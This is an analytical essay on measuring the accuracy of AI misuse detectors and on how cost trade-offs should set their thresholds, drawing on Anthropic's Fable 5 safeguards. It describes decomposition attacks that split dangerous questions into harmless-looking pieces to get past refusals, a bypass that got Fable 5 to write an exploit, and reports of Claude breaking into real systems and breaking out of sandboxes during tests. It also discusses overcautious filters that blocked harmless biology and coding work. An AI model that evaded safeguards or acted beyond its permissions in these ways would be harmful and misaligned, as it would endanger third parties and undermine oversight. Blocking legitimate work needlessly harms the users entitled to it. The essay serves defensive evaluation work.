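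Companies occasionally report both the share of traffic and the share of organisations affected. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it estimated that a safeguard on requests about building advanced AI would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A reader who saw only the traffic figure might conclude that hardly anyone would notice the safeguard, when some organisations would probably notice it a good deal.

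### Misuse spread over many requests

Some misuse is visible only across several messages. A person who wants help with a harmful project can divide it into smaller tasks, most of which look like ordinary study or programming, and ask for each one separately. The evidence is in the combination of requests, so a detector that reads one request at a time has none to work with. Lowering its threshold doesn't help much, because each request is similar to those of many harmless users.

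In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how often an attacker could get correct answers to dangerous questions by splitting them up. They had a language model rewrite existing biology test questions to be more dangerous, then kept only the 50 of 4,800 candidates that a safety-trained model refused and weaker models usually got wrong. The attacker used a weak model without safeguards to split each question up, put the pieces to a stronger model and combine the answers. OpenAI's o3 refused more than 90% of the questions when asked directly, but the attacker answered 69% correctly with o3's help on the pieces.

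To test detection, Brown and colleagues labelled a prompt unsafe if it came from one of the refused questions and safe if it came from one of the original test questions, which models almost always answer. Llama Guard 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on pieces of split-up questions. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

They then moved the decision from the prompt to the user. For each user, the system kept a short list of the most suspicious prompts so far and showed it to the detector along with the new prompt. The results on split-up questions were:

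| Detector | One prompt at a time | With the user's most suspicious prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, further trained | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The general-purpose model is worse on single prompts but better on users, so a ranking by prompt would have led an operator to choose the wrong detector for this job. The models are old, so the gap between the two columns is now more informative than the scores. The comparison also favors user-level detection, because it assumes that the operator can trace all of a person's requests to one user. Even then, a user who mixed in many harmless requests could raise the false-positive rates of all the detectors.

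The labels are a second explanation for the low scores on single prompts. Brown and colleagues counted a piece as unsafe because of where it came from, even if the text was innocuous. Someone labelling an innocuous piece by its content would call it harmless and count a flag on it as a false alarm. A detector can thus get a perfect score on a benchmark of single messages labelled by content while missing every project of this kind.

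Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, counts each campaign as one case. In one case, an espionage actor apparently linked to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations. The actor used AI to research and register internet domains, set up servers, build phishing tools, rewrite malware that security products had detected and organise stolen data. Some of those tasks are plainly malicious, but thousands of legitimate customers also register domains.

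In another of the cases, counting accounts is a poor substitute for counting campaigns. Several operators, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, appeared to work separately with their own tools, but Anthropic's investigators concluded that they belonged to one operation. During that operation, an attacker used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because the account behind a stolen key belongs to a victim, giving the whole account one label means that either the victim's own requests count as misuse or the attacker's requests count as harmless.

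Anthropic says these cases are the most notable activity it found and "aren't typical misuse." They show that such campaigns exist, but they can't show what share of misuse takes this form or how many campaigns the company missed.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company can't analyse each interaction separately and then discard it, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. For this reason, Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5, but many firms in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Under the new system, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage while automated monitors look for patterns in a rolling window of traffic, including signs of stolen credentials. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting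 AI Misuse*, reported that the system entered public beta in November.

The length of time for which data is stored is part of the definition of a case. A campaign that sends one revealing request every six weeks would never have two such requests in a 30-day window. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic defends storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without arguing for 30 days specifically.

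The system can also send its flags straight to the customer, whose staff decide whether the flagged activity was misuse. This is sensible for a bank whose records outsiders may not read, but the staff's decisions then become the reference labels. One bank's reviewers might dismiss a flag that another's would treat as an insider threat, so precision pooled across customers would average over different standards as well as different traffic.

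If a campaign uses many accounts, an operator can group conversations by similarity rather than by account. Anthropic's Clio tool, described in Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), extracts features such as the topic from each conversation and clusters similar ones. A cluster of near-identical requests from fifty new accounts may stand out even if no single account does, but fifty students with the same homework would also form a cluster.

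### When the reference label comes from another model

A company with millions of conversations a day can have people label only a tiny fraction of them, so the reference label is often another model's verdict. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a deployed system. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation. This uses little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. 凤凰网 reports an overhead of under 2%.

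At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had judged potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 78% is a rate of agreement with the stronger classifier, which would equal recall if that classifier were always right.

Recall measured against another classifier's labels can differ greatly from true recall. Suppose the stronger classifier, which supplies the labels, catches 80% of real misuse and never raises a false alarm. Self-assessment catches 78% of that 80%, or 62% of all misuse. Nobody has measured how it does on the other 20%, where it could catch everything or nothing, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

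There is some reason to expect the low end of that range. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained the system on assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. A system trained this way tends to miss the same kinds of misuse as the model it learned from. If the classifier used in the evaluation also misses them, they do not appear in the results.

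In a test of four model sizes, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. Recall here measures agreement with a stronger "teacher" model, so it would rise whether larger models understand harm better or only imitate the teacher better. A more informative experiment removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall in the missing categories hardly fell, which suggests that the model was using a general understanding of harm and hadn't just memorised the teacher's verdicts on familiar cases.

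Zhang and colleagues also write that, since June, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. This is better evidence of the system's practical value than the 78%, because it doesn't depend on agreement. It also shows that the earlier methods had lower recall than their own flags could have revealed. An evaluator who used those methods as the reference would have counted these discoveries as false alarms by self-assessment.

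The discoveries alone don't establish self-assessment's recall, but comparing two detectors' results can give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose the older methods find 800 misusing accounts and self-assessment finds 500, with 400 accounts on both lists. The older methods caught 400 of the 500, or 80%. If those 500 are typical of all misusing accounts, the older methods' 800 are about 80% of a total of 1,000. The two methods found 900 different accounts between them, so both missed about 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too low if both methods find the same obvious cases, which seems likely for two detectors trained on similar policies.

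A 1% false-positive rate is also too high for people to read every flag. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would be about 7%. Anthropic uses the system for background monitoring. Every night it groups flags by organisation and sends those with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team, according to 凤凰网. Legitimate security testers would still trigger many flags each, as in the clustered example above. To address this, Anthropic lets an administrator add a note to the instruction that approves research on a particular target.

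### Estimating what nobody flagged

When reviewers read only flagged conversations, they can measure precision but not recall. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of a million conversations and reviewers find that 600 are misuse, so precision is 60%. Recall is the share of all misuse cases that the detector flagged, so it also depends on how many it missed, which reviewers can't learn from the flagged conversations. If one in 10,000 of the other 999,000 conversations is misuse, the detector missed about 100 cases and its recall is 86%. If the rate is one in 1,000, it missed about 1,000 and its recall is 38%.

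Large collections of detected cases have the same limitation. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had identified, and that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts can show only what detected attackers do, and other attackers may have escaped detection because they behave differently.

Cases reported by outsiders offer a partial check on recall. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources, alongside detection tools, among the ways the company learns of misuse. If partners report 20 campaigns and the detectors had already flagged 15 of them, recall is about 75% on the kind of campaign partners notice. But partners probably notice campaigns that have already done damage, and these may be easier or harder to detect than the rest.

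Auditing a random sample of unflagged traffic fixes the problem. In the example, reviewers could read a random 10,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations. If they find five cases of misuse, the estimated number of missed cases is 5 / 10,000 × 999,000, or about 500, which puts recall at 55%. The 95% range for recall is wide, from 34% to 79%, because it is based on only five cases. If they find none, by the rule of three there could be up to 300 missed cases, so recall is at least 67%. To establish that recall is at least 90%, they would have to read about 45,000 unflagged conversations without finding any misuse.

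Auditors can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where they expect misses, such as just below the threshold, as long as they weight each case they find by one divided by its chance of being sampled. If reviewers read one in ten of the conversations just below the threshold and one in 110 of the rest, each case they find counts as 10 in the first group and 110 in the second. They still have to sample the rest, because a detector's worst failures may be cases it scores very low.

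Traffic can also escape review by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both blocking and logging for about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over what they had typed. A search like this can cover every message, but the model can fail to flag some misuse. People would have to read a random sample of the messages it didn't flag to estimate how much it missed.

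An easier check is to see whether a search finds cases already known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) used this check when reviewing the conduct of Anthropic's models, after three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and left out a set that contained a fourth incident. A wider search covered 481 million. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan passed on, and found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four is compatible with a recall of about 47%. The four may also have been easier to find than an unknown incident, because the people who designed the wider search knew about them.

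Meta and YouTube do publish estimates of the share of views that go to content breaking their rules. People review random samples of what users view, so the estimates don't depend on what the platforms' detectors flag. The unit is again a choice. Because the platforms sample views, a post is more likely to be included the more it is viewed, and a harmful post that nobody sees is never included. The estimates therefore measure users' exposure to such content and are a poor guide to how many people post it.

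If a model reads the random sample instead, the result is the model's flag rate, which is not the same as prevalence. For example, Anthropic has a research tool in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each. To get from a flag rate q to prevalence, an evaluator can rearrange the earlier formula for the flag rate:

π = (q − F) / (R − F)

Suppose a model with a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1.2% of a random sample. The corrected prevalence is (1.2 − 1) / (78 − 1), or 0.26%, less than a quarter of the raw figure. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

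When misuse is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 0.9%, the corrected prevalence estimate becomes 0.39%, and if it is 1.1%, the estimate becomes 0.13%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point therefore raises or lowers the estimate by half. At a false-positive rate of 1.3%, the formula gives a negative prevalence. An evaluator has to know the false-positive rate to within a margin much smaller than the prevalence being measured.

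The error rates also have to come from similar traffic. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, notes that a language model used as a classifier has no information about whether positive cases are rare in the population it is classifying or someone has made them common. Giving it this information may not help, because it may not use it properly. Pospisil recommends treating the model's verdict as one input to a simple statistical model. If people label a random sample of the traffic in question, the statistical model can estimate how likely a "yes" from the language model is to be correct in that traffic.

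### A few wrong labels

Human labels contain errors too, and a few can make a low false-positive rate look much higher than it is. Suppose a test has 10,000 conversations labelled harmless, but 20 of them (0.2%) are misuse that the labellers missed. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.01% flags about one of the 9,980 that are harmless. If its recall is 90%, it also flags 18 of the 20 mislabelled ones. All 19 are counted as false positives, so the measured rate is about 0.19%, roughly 19 times the true rate.

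If m is the share of mislabelled cases among those labelled harmless,

measured false-positive rate = (1 − m)F + mR

The second term grows with recall, so the test penalises a detector for catching more misuse. A detector with the same true false-positive rate but only 50% recall would have a measured rate of 0.11% and look much better. If labelling errors are to inflate a true rate of 0.01% by less than a tenth, no more than about one in 90,000 of the cases labelled harmless can be misuse. Few groups of human reviewers are likely to be that accurate.

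At a 1% false-positive rate, mislabeled cases have little effect on the number of apparent false alarms. In the earlier example, a stronger classifier caught 80% of misuse, so up to 200 of the 1,000 real cases in a million conversations would be wrongly labeled benign. Even if self-assessment flagged all 200, they would make up only 2% of its roughly 10,000 apparent false alarms.

The usual remedy is to reread every case where the detector and the label disagree, which in the small test means 19 conversations. This corrects the false-positive rate well but slightly overstates the detector's recall, because the 18 newly found cases become correct detections while the two mislabelled cases that the detector also missed stay labelled harmless. Rereading a random sample of the agreements as well would reveal this bias.

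Reviewers auditing unflagged traffic can make the opposite mistake. If those who found five cases in 10,000 conversations had also mistaken 0.1% of the harmless ones for misuse, they would have reported 15 cases, and estimated recall would have fallen from 55% to 29%. A second, more careful reading of those 15 would prevent this.

### Breaking the rules and causing harm

Careful labellers can also disagree because they define misuse differently. Under one definition, a case is misuse if it breaks the operator's policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for example, prohibits some things for everyone and adds requirements for particular uses, such as products for minors. Labellers can apply written rules fairly consistently, and the operator needs to know about violations to enforce the rules. Under the other definition, a case is misuse if it would cause harm, which is closer to what most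 people worry about but much harder to judge.

The choice of what counts as a case can change every metric. Suppose that of a million conversations, 2,000 break the policy, and 50 of those would lead to serious harm. A detector flags 2,000 conversations, of which 1,500 break the policy, including 30 of the 50 that would lead to serious harm.

| What counts as misuse | Cases | Recall | Precision |
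|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 2,000 | 75% | 75% |
| Would cause serious harm | 50 | 60% | 1.5% |

A company could truthfully report that three quarters of its alarms are real even if a critic could show that over 98% of the same alarms concern nothing dangerous. Fable 5's blocks on school biology raised the same ambiguity.

Harm also depends on what the model does with a request. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts, then scoring the request and the response separately. On 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. A detector would have 1,849 cases to catch on each model if requests were counted, but only about 800 on the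 open-weight model and fewer than 20 on each of the closed models if harmful responses were counted. Self-assessment records whether Claude refused, so an evaluator using it could report both counts.

Having cyber experts judge whether the output is dangerous, as Oathout and colleagues also advise, removes only some of the guesswork, because harm usually depends on what happens after the conversation. For example, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked, among other things, research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the block.

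The person's intentions may be just as hard to observe. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier for nuclear weapons queries caught 94.8% of them in tests, with no false positives. The test prompts were synthetic, so the people who wrote them could decide in advance which were dangerous. In practice, the article notes, it can be hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. If 99 researchers and one would-be bomb-maker send the same message, a labeller who sees only the text has to give all 100 copies the same label. Labelling them harmless misses the bomb-maker, while labelling them misuse gives a perfect score to a detector that also flags the 99 researchers.

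## The unequal costs of missed misuse and false alarms

If an operator can't tell one bomb-maker's message from those of 99 researchers, it has to treat all 100 the same way. Flagging them all stops the bomb-maker but interrupts the 99 researchers, which is worthwhile only if missing the bomb-maker is more than 99 times as bad as interrupting one researcher. Recall and the false-positive rate don't measure how bad each kind of error is, so someone has to decide that separately.

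### Expected cost and the best threshold

Write c_M for the cost of one missed case of misuse and c_A for the cost of one false alarm. With prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F, the average cost per conversation is

expected cost = π(1 − R) × c_M + (1 − π)F × c_A

Only the ratio k = c_M / c_A matters for comparing detectors. It is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss.

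Take two new detectors, A and B, and a million conversations of which 1,000 are misuse:

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Missed misuse | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 2% | 50 | 19,980 |
| Detector B | 80% | 0.2% | 200 | 1,998 |

A catches 150 more cases than B but raises 17,982 more false alarms, or about 120 for each extra case. A is therefore the better choice only if one miss is worse than about 120 false alarms. If a miss is only as bad as ten false alarms, A's errors are as bad as 20,480 false alarms and B's are as bad as 3,998. Having no detector would be as bad as 10,000, so an operator who weighs errors this way would do better to switch A off.

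The same reasoning gives the best threshold for a single detector. If a case has probability p of being misuse, ignoring it costs p × c_M on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_A. Flagging is cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + k)

With k = 120, the operator should flag anything with more than a 0.8% chance of being misuse. This rule needs scores that are accurate probabilities on the operator's own traffic, which many detectors don't provide. An operator without them can use the ROC curve and keep lowering the threshold as long as

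gain in recall / gain in false-positive rate > (1 − π) / (πk)

When a missed case of misuse is weighted 120 times as heavily as a false alarm (k = 120) and prevalence is 0.1%, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point is worthwhile only if recall rises by at least 8.3 points. At a prevalence of 0.01%, recall has to rise by at least 83 points, so an operator with the same k but rarer misuse should use a stricter threshold.

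### The costs inside familiar scores

Anyone who ranks detectors by a standard score is using some value of k, usually without having chosen it. For accuracy, k is 1. For F1 it is less obvious. In the formula 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), flagging one more case with probability p of being misuse adds 2p to the top, on average, and 1 to the bottom. That raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. Comparing this with the threshold rule gives

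k implied by F1 = 2 / F1 − 1

When a detector has an F1 of 0.9, an extra flag raises its score only if an operator who considers one miss as bad as 1.2 false alarms would accept that flag. At an F1 of 0.42, which is B's score at 0.1% prevalence, one miss is equivalent to 3.7 false alarms. F1 therefore gives misses less weight relative to false alarms as a detector's score rises. The F1 ranking of A and B also changes with prevalence, even if the consequences of each error stay the same. A leads by 0.96 to 0.89 on a balanced test, but B leads by 0.42 to 0.09 at 0.1% prevalence.

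In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) described a related problem with AUROC that he considered more serious than the well-known one of crossing curves. An evaluator who doesn't know operators' costs has to average over many possible values, assuming that each operator will pick the best threshold for its own costs. Hand showed that AUROC amounts to such an average, in which the weight on each cost ratio depends on how the detector's own scores are distributed.

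Detectors X and Y from the discussion of ROC curves, whose curves each consist of two straight pieces, show how this works. By the slope rule, each piece contains the best thresholds for one value of k, and AUROC weights that value by the share of cases whose scores fall on the piece. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the weights are:

| Detector | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Weight in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
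| X | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| X | 2,500 | 99.8% |
| Y | 105 | 10% |
| Y | 18,000 | 90% |

X's score of 0.80 therefore almost entirely reflects how it would serve an operator who considers a miss as bad as 2,500 false alarms, while Y's 0.925 mostly reflects how it would serve one who considers a miss as bad as 18,000. A later paper by Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), compares weighting errors differently for each detector to "letting the choice of measuring instrument depend on the object being measured".

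Hand's alternative, the *H measure*, applies one distribution of costs to every classifier. Hand recommended reporting it twice, once with the researcher's own beliefs about costs and once with a standard distribution that peaks where the two errors cost the same. That standard fits misuse badly, because it gives only about 0.02% of the weight to cases where a miss costs more than 120 times as much as a false alarm. The 2012 paper replaced this standard with an asymmetric distribution for problems where one class is rare. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), among other papers, criticized the whole approach as arbitrary.

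The main reply came from Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, and the same three developed it in a longer paper. Hand's result depends on operators always choosing the best threshold, and in practice they may choose it some other way. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, compared a naive Bayes model with an AUROC of 0.79 and a decision tree with 0.67. They gave every cost proportion, meaning one error's share of the two costs combined, equal weight, and calculated the expected loss under three ways of setting the threshold:

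| Threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Set to the score that equals the cost proportion | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Set so that the share flagged equals the cost proportion | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Under the third rule, expected loss is a linear function of AUROC for every classifier, and the distribution of costs is the same for all of them. AUROC is therefore coherent under this rule, and ranking by it correctly puts the naive Bayes model first, though that model is not the best choice under the other two rules.

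This answers the objection that AUROC is incoherent, but it does little to justify using AUROC to score misuse detectors. An operator who followed the third rule and considered a miss as bad as 120 false alarms would flag 120/121 of its traffic, or 99%, which no chatbot operator does.

### Results over a range of costs

An evaluator who doesn't know the operator's costs can show results for many of them. A *cost curve*, a method from the computer scientists Drummond and Holte, combines prevalence and costs on the horizontal axis:

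x = πc_M / (πc_M + (1 − π)c_A)

The vertical axis shows expected cost, rescaled to (1 − R)x + F(1 − x). Each operating point is a straight line from its false-positive rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. A's line runs from 0.02 to 0.05, and B's runs from 0.002 to 0.20. They cross at x = 0.107, which corresponds to k = 120 at a prevalence of 0.1% and k = 1,200 at 0.01%. An operator can find its own x and choose the operating point whose line is lower there.

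*Net benefit*, which medical researchers use for diagnostic tests, is easier to explain to people who don't read curves. It is the number of true alarms minus the number of false alarms divided by k, so its unit is one caught case of misuse. Per million conversations at 0.1% prevalence:

| One miss costs as much as | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | −1,048 | 600 |
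| 100 false alarms | 750 | 780 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 930 | 798 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 948 | 800 |

The choice of k matters a lot in the first row but very little between the last two. An operator who is sure only that k is above 1,000 can choose A without settling on an exact figure.

*Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications* (2011) correctly objects that an evaluation with costs supplied by users is basically subjective. But F1 and AUROC also contain implicit costs, and readers can at least dispute costs that are stated.

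### Fable 5's withdrawal and return

In June 2026 a single miss led the US government to place export controls on Claude Fable 5, three days after its launch, and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access by foreign nationals and that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June.

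The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

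The 99% is recall on one known technique and doesn't measure how much other cyber misuse the system catches. Anthropic published no figure for the additional false alarms, so readers can't weigh the change's benefits against its drawbacks.

Anthropic argued that the original miss did little damage. In its tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and a government might reasonably worry that a technique that works on ordinary bugs would also work on worse ones. But if Anthropic was right, the new classifier raised more false alarms and improved security very little. The company and most users still benefited, because the model became available again. For an operator, c_M includes the effects of what a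 government may do when it hears of a bypass, and these can be far larger than the harm from the misuse itself.

### The safety margin and the fallback

Fable 5 was already blocking many harmless requests on purpose. In a post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment at Fable 5's return |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
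| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing logs | Allow |

The *safety margin* is the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. It covers much of the third tier and some of the fourth, and Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Under the threshold rule, a wide margin means a low p and therefore a high k. A company that knowingly blocks requests with a 1% chance of being harmful is acting as if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a small bypass may unlock only requests inside the margin and leave the dangerous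 ones blocked.

Fallback makes a high k easier to defend, because a weaker model's answer is better for a harmless user than a refusal. Suppose a fallback is a tenth as bad for that user as a refusal. A would then beat B once a miss was more than 12 times as bad as a refusal, instead of 120 times. But an attacker also gets the weaker model's answer. If that answer enables half as much harm as the stronger model's would, catching the request prevents only the other half, and the break-even point rises from 12 times to 24.

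The value of correctly flagging a cyberattack is the difference between how much Fable and its substitute would help the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers fired consistently across all its tests of cyber ability, and that Fable 5.1 therefore gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does. The fallback can also disrupt harmless users' work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

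### Fewer blocks

Over the following months, Anthropic cut the number of blocks three times. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding agent. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

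The cuts answered a real complaint. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. But a drop in blocks can come from a better detector or from a looser threshold, and the two look the same in a flag rate. Suppose detector A's operator reduces its flags by 60%, from 20,930 per million conversations to 8,372:

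| | Flags | Misuse caught, of 1,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20,930 | 950 | 19,980 |
| After, with a better detector | 8,372 | 950 | 7,422 |
| After, with a looser threshold | 8,372 | 850 | 7,522 |

The looser threshold lets through 100 more cases of misuse, three times as many as before, and nothing in the 60% reveals it.

For biology, Anthropic says that it rewrote the classifier's rules to define exceptions for harmless uses in detail, asked experts for feedback and retrained the classifier on new data. These changes seem to improve the detector, but the only statement about recall is that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That could describe a recall of 99% or 85%.

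The evidence for cybersecurity is better. The system card reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of recall on harmful requests and, in other tests, blocked less defensive work than Fable 5's did. A better detector would produce unchanged recall with fewer false alarms, but the recall test would probably miss a moderate loosening of the threshold, because a saturated test contains only cases the classifier catches easily and a looser threshold misses borderline cases first. For the tests on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic flagged by its monitoring probes and used a language model to label it, which leaves out any misuse the probes missed.

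Part of the September cut came from a third cause, a change in what Anthropic chose to block. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block searches for flaws that other models couldn't easily find. Less than three months after the Amazon report, Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not to write exploits for them. The announcement describes the result in one place as 60% fewer false positives and in another as 60% fewer interventions. These are different claims, since a correct block under the old policy was an intervention but not a false positive.

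The meaning of the 85% figure changes in a similar way. In August it applied to all biology fallbacks, and by September it applied to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two could be close if nearly all the fallbacks at launch were for such questions. The difference would still matter to a virologist, because virology requests still go to Opus 5.

The November figure is an average of a 60% fall in cyber blocks and a 40% fall in biology blocks. If those were the only blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. That may well be right, and repeated retraining makes some real improvement likely. Readers could check the claim if Anthropic ran the old and new classifiers on the same set of difficult misuse and the same sample of harmless traffic,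 under the same policy, and published each classifier's rates of missed misuse and false alarms.

### Whether a catastrophe justifies any number of false alarms

Anthropic defends its original biology block by citing the potential harm. It found in testing that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon-maker abilities unavailable elsewhere, and that the result "could potentially be catastrophic". The alternative to a very broad classifier was to hold the model back for weeks or months. A few million misdirected homework questions seem trivial compared with a possible pandemic.

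In a made-up example, a false alarm costs a user $1 of time and a disaster costs $1 trillion. If one missed request in a million leads to disaster, a miss costs $1 million on average, as much as a million false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, these costs would favour A over B by a factor of more than 8,000.

But requests that could lead to a pandemic are surely much rarer than one in 1,000. If they are one in ten million, A raises about 1.2 million extra false alarms for each extra case it catches. B is then slightly better if the chance of disaster is one in a million, but A is better by a factor of eight if that chance is one in 100,000. Nobody can estimate the chance to within a factor of ten, because there is no record of such disasters to count. The argument from catastrophe is therefore weaker than it looks, since the misuse that is most harmful to miss is also the rarest, and its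 rarity tends to offset the harm of each miss.

If c_M has no limit, the argument also justifies blocking every request and withholding the fallback model. Anthropic released Fable 5 because it thought access was worth something, and it later allowed far more biology questions without claiming that the new classifier catches everything the old one did. Both decisions make sense only if c_M is finite.

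A false alarm doesn't always cost $1 either. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a French news report from June, says that security researchers found that even simple code analysis set off Fable 5's filters. If a false alarm keeps a defender from getting help finding a flaw, an attacker may find it first and exploit it. Oathout and colleagues point out that the people who ask AI models for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders.

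Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. One of its examples is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that delayed a drug like that could lead to deaths, though the delay would be as hard to measure as the disaster the classifier was meant to prevent. The average harm from a false alarm combines cases like this with pupils' questions about giraffes, but blocking a modest number of drug researchers could do more harm than blocking a very large number of pupils.

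A missed misuse adds only the harm that the attacker couldn't have done anyway, so it matters what other models will help with. In tests by Oathout and colleagues, every closed frontier model gave usable offensive help on fewer than 16% of the prompts, compared with 44% for the leading open-weight model. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, but the gap is large. For routine hacking, a strict filter mostly sends attackers to another model and leaves defenders without help. This reasoning doesn't apply to abilities that only the strongest models have, which are the ones Anthropic says it is worried about. It therefore supports narrow filters around those abilities rather than no filters at all.

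A heavy penalty for missed misuse is defensible for frontier biology, and for a short period after a launch, when the developer doesn't yet know what a better classifier could do, but it is much harder to defend for debugging.

Better information about users can reduce both kinds of error. For example, an operator that has verified 90 of the 99 researchers can let them through and face only ten uncertain cases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. This doesn't help researchers whose institutions haven't applied, and it makes stolen accounts more valuable.

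### Grading the severity of a miss

All the formulas so far use one c_M for every miss, although a jailbreak that yields a port scanner and one that yields an attack on a power grid are hardly comparable. Anthropic has drafted a *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0, informational, to CJS-4, critical, and adds up scores on four axes:

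- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- *Breadth*: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower.

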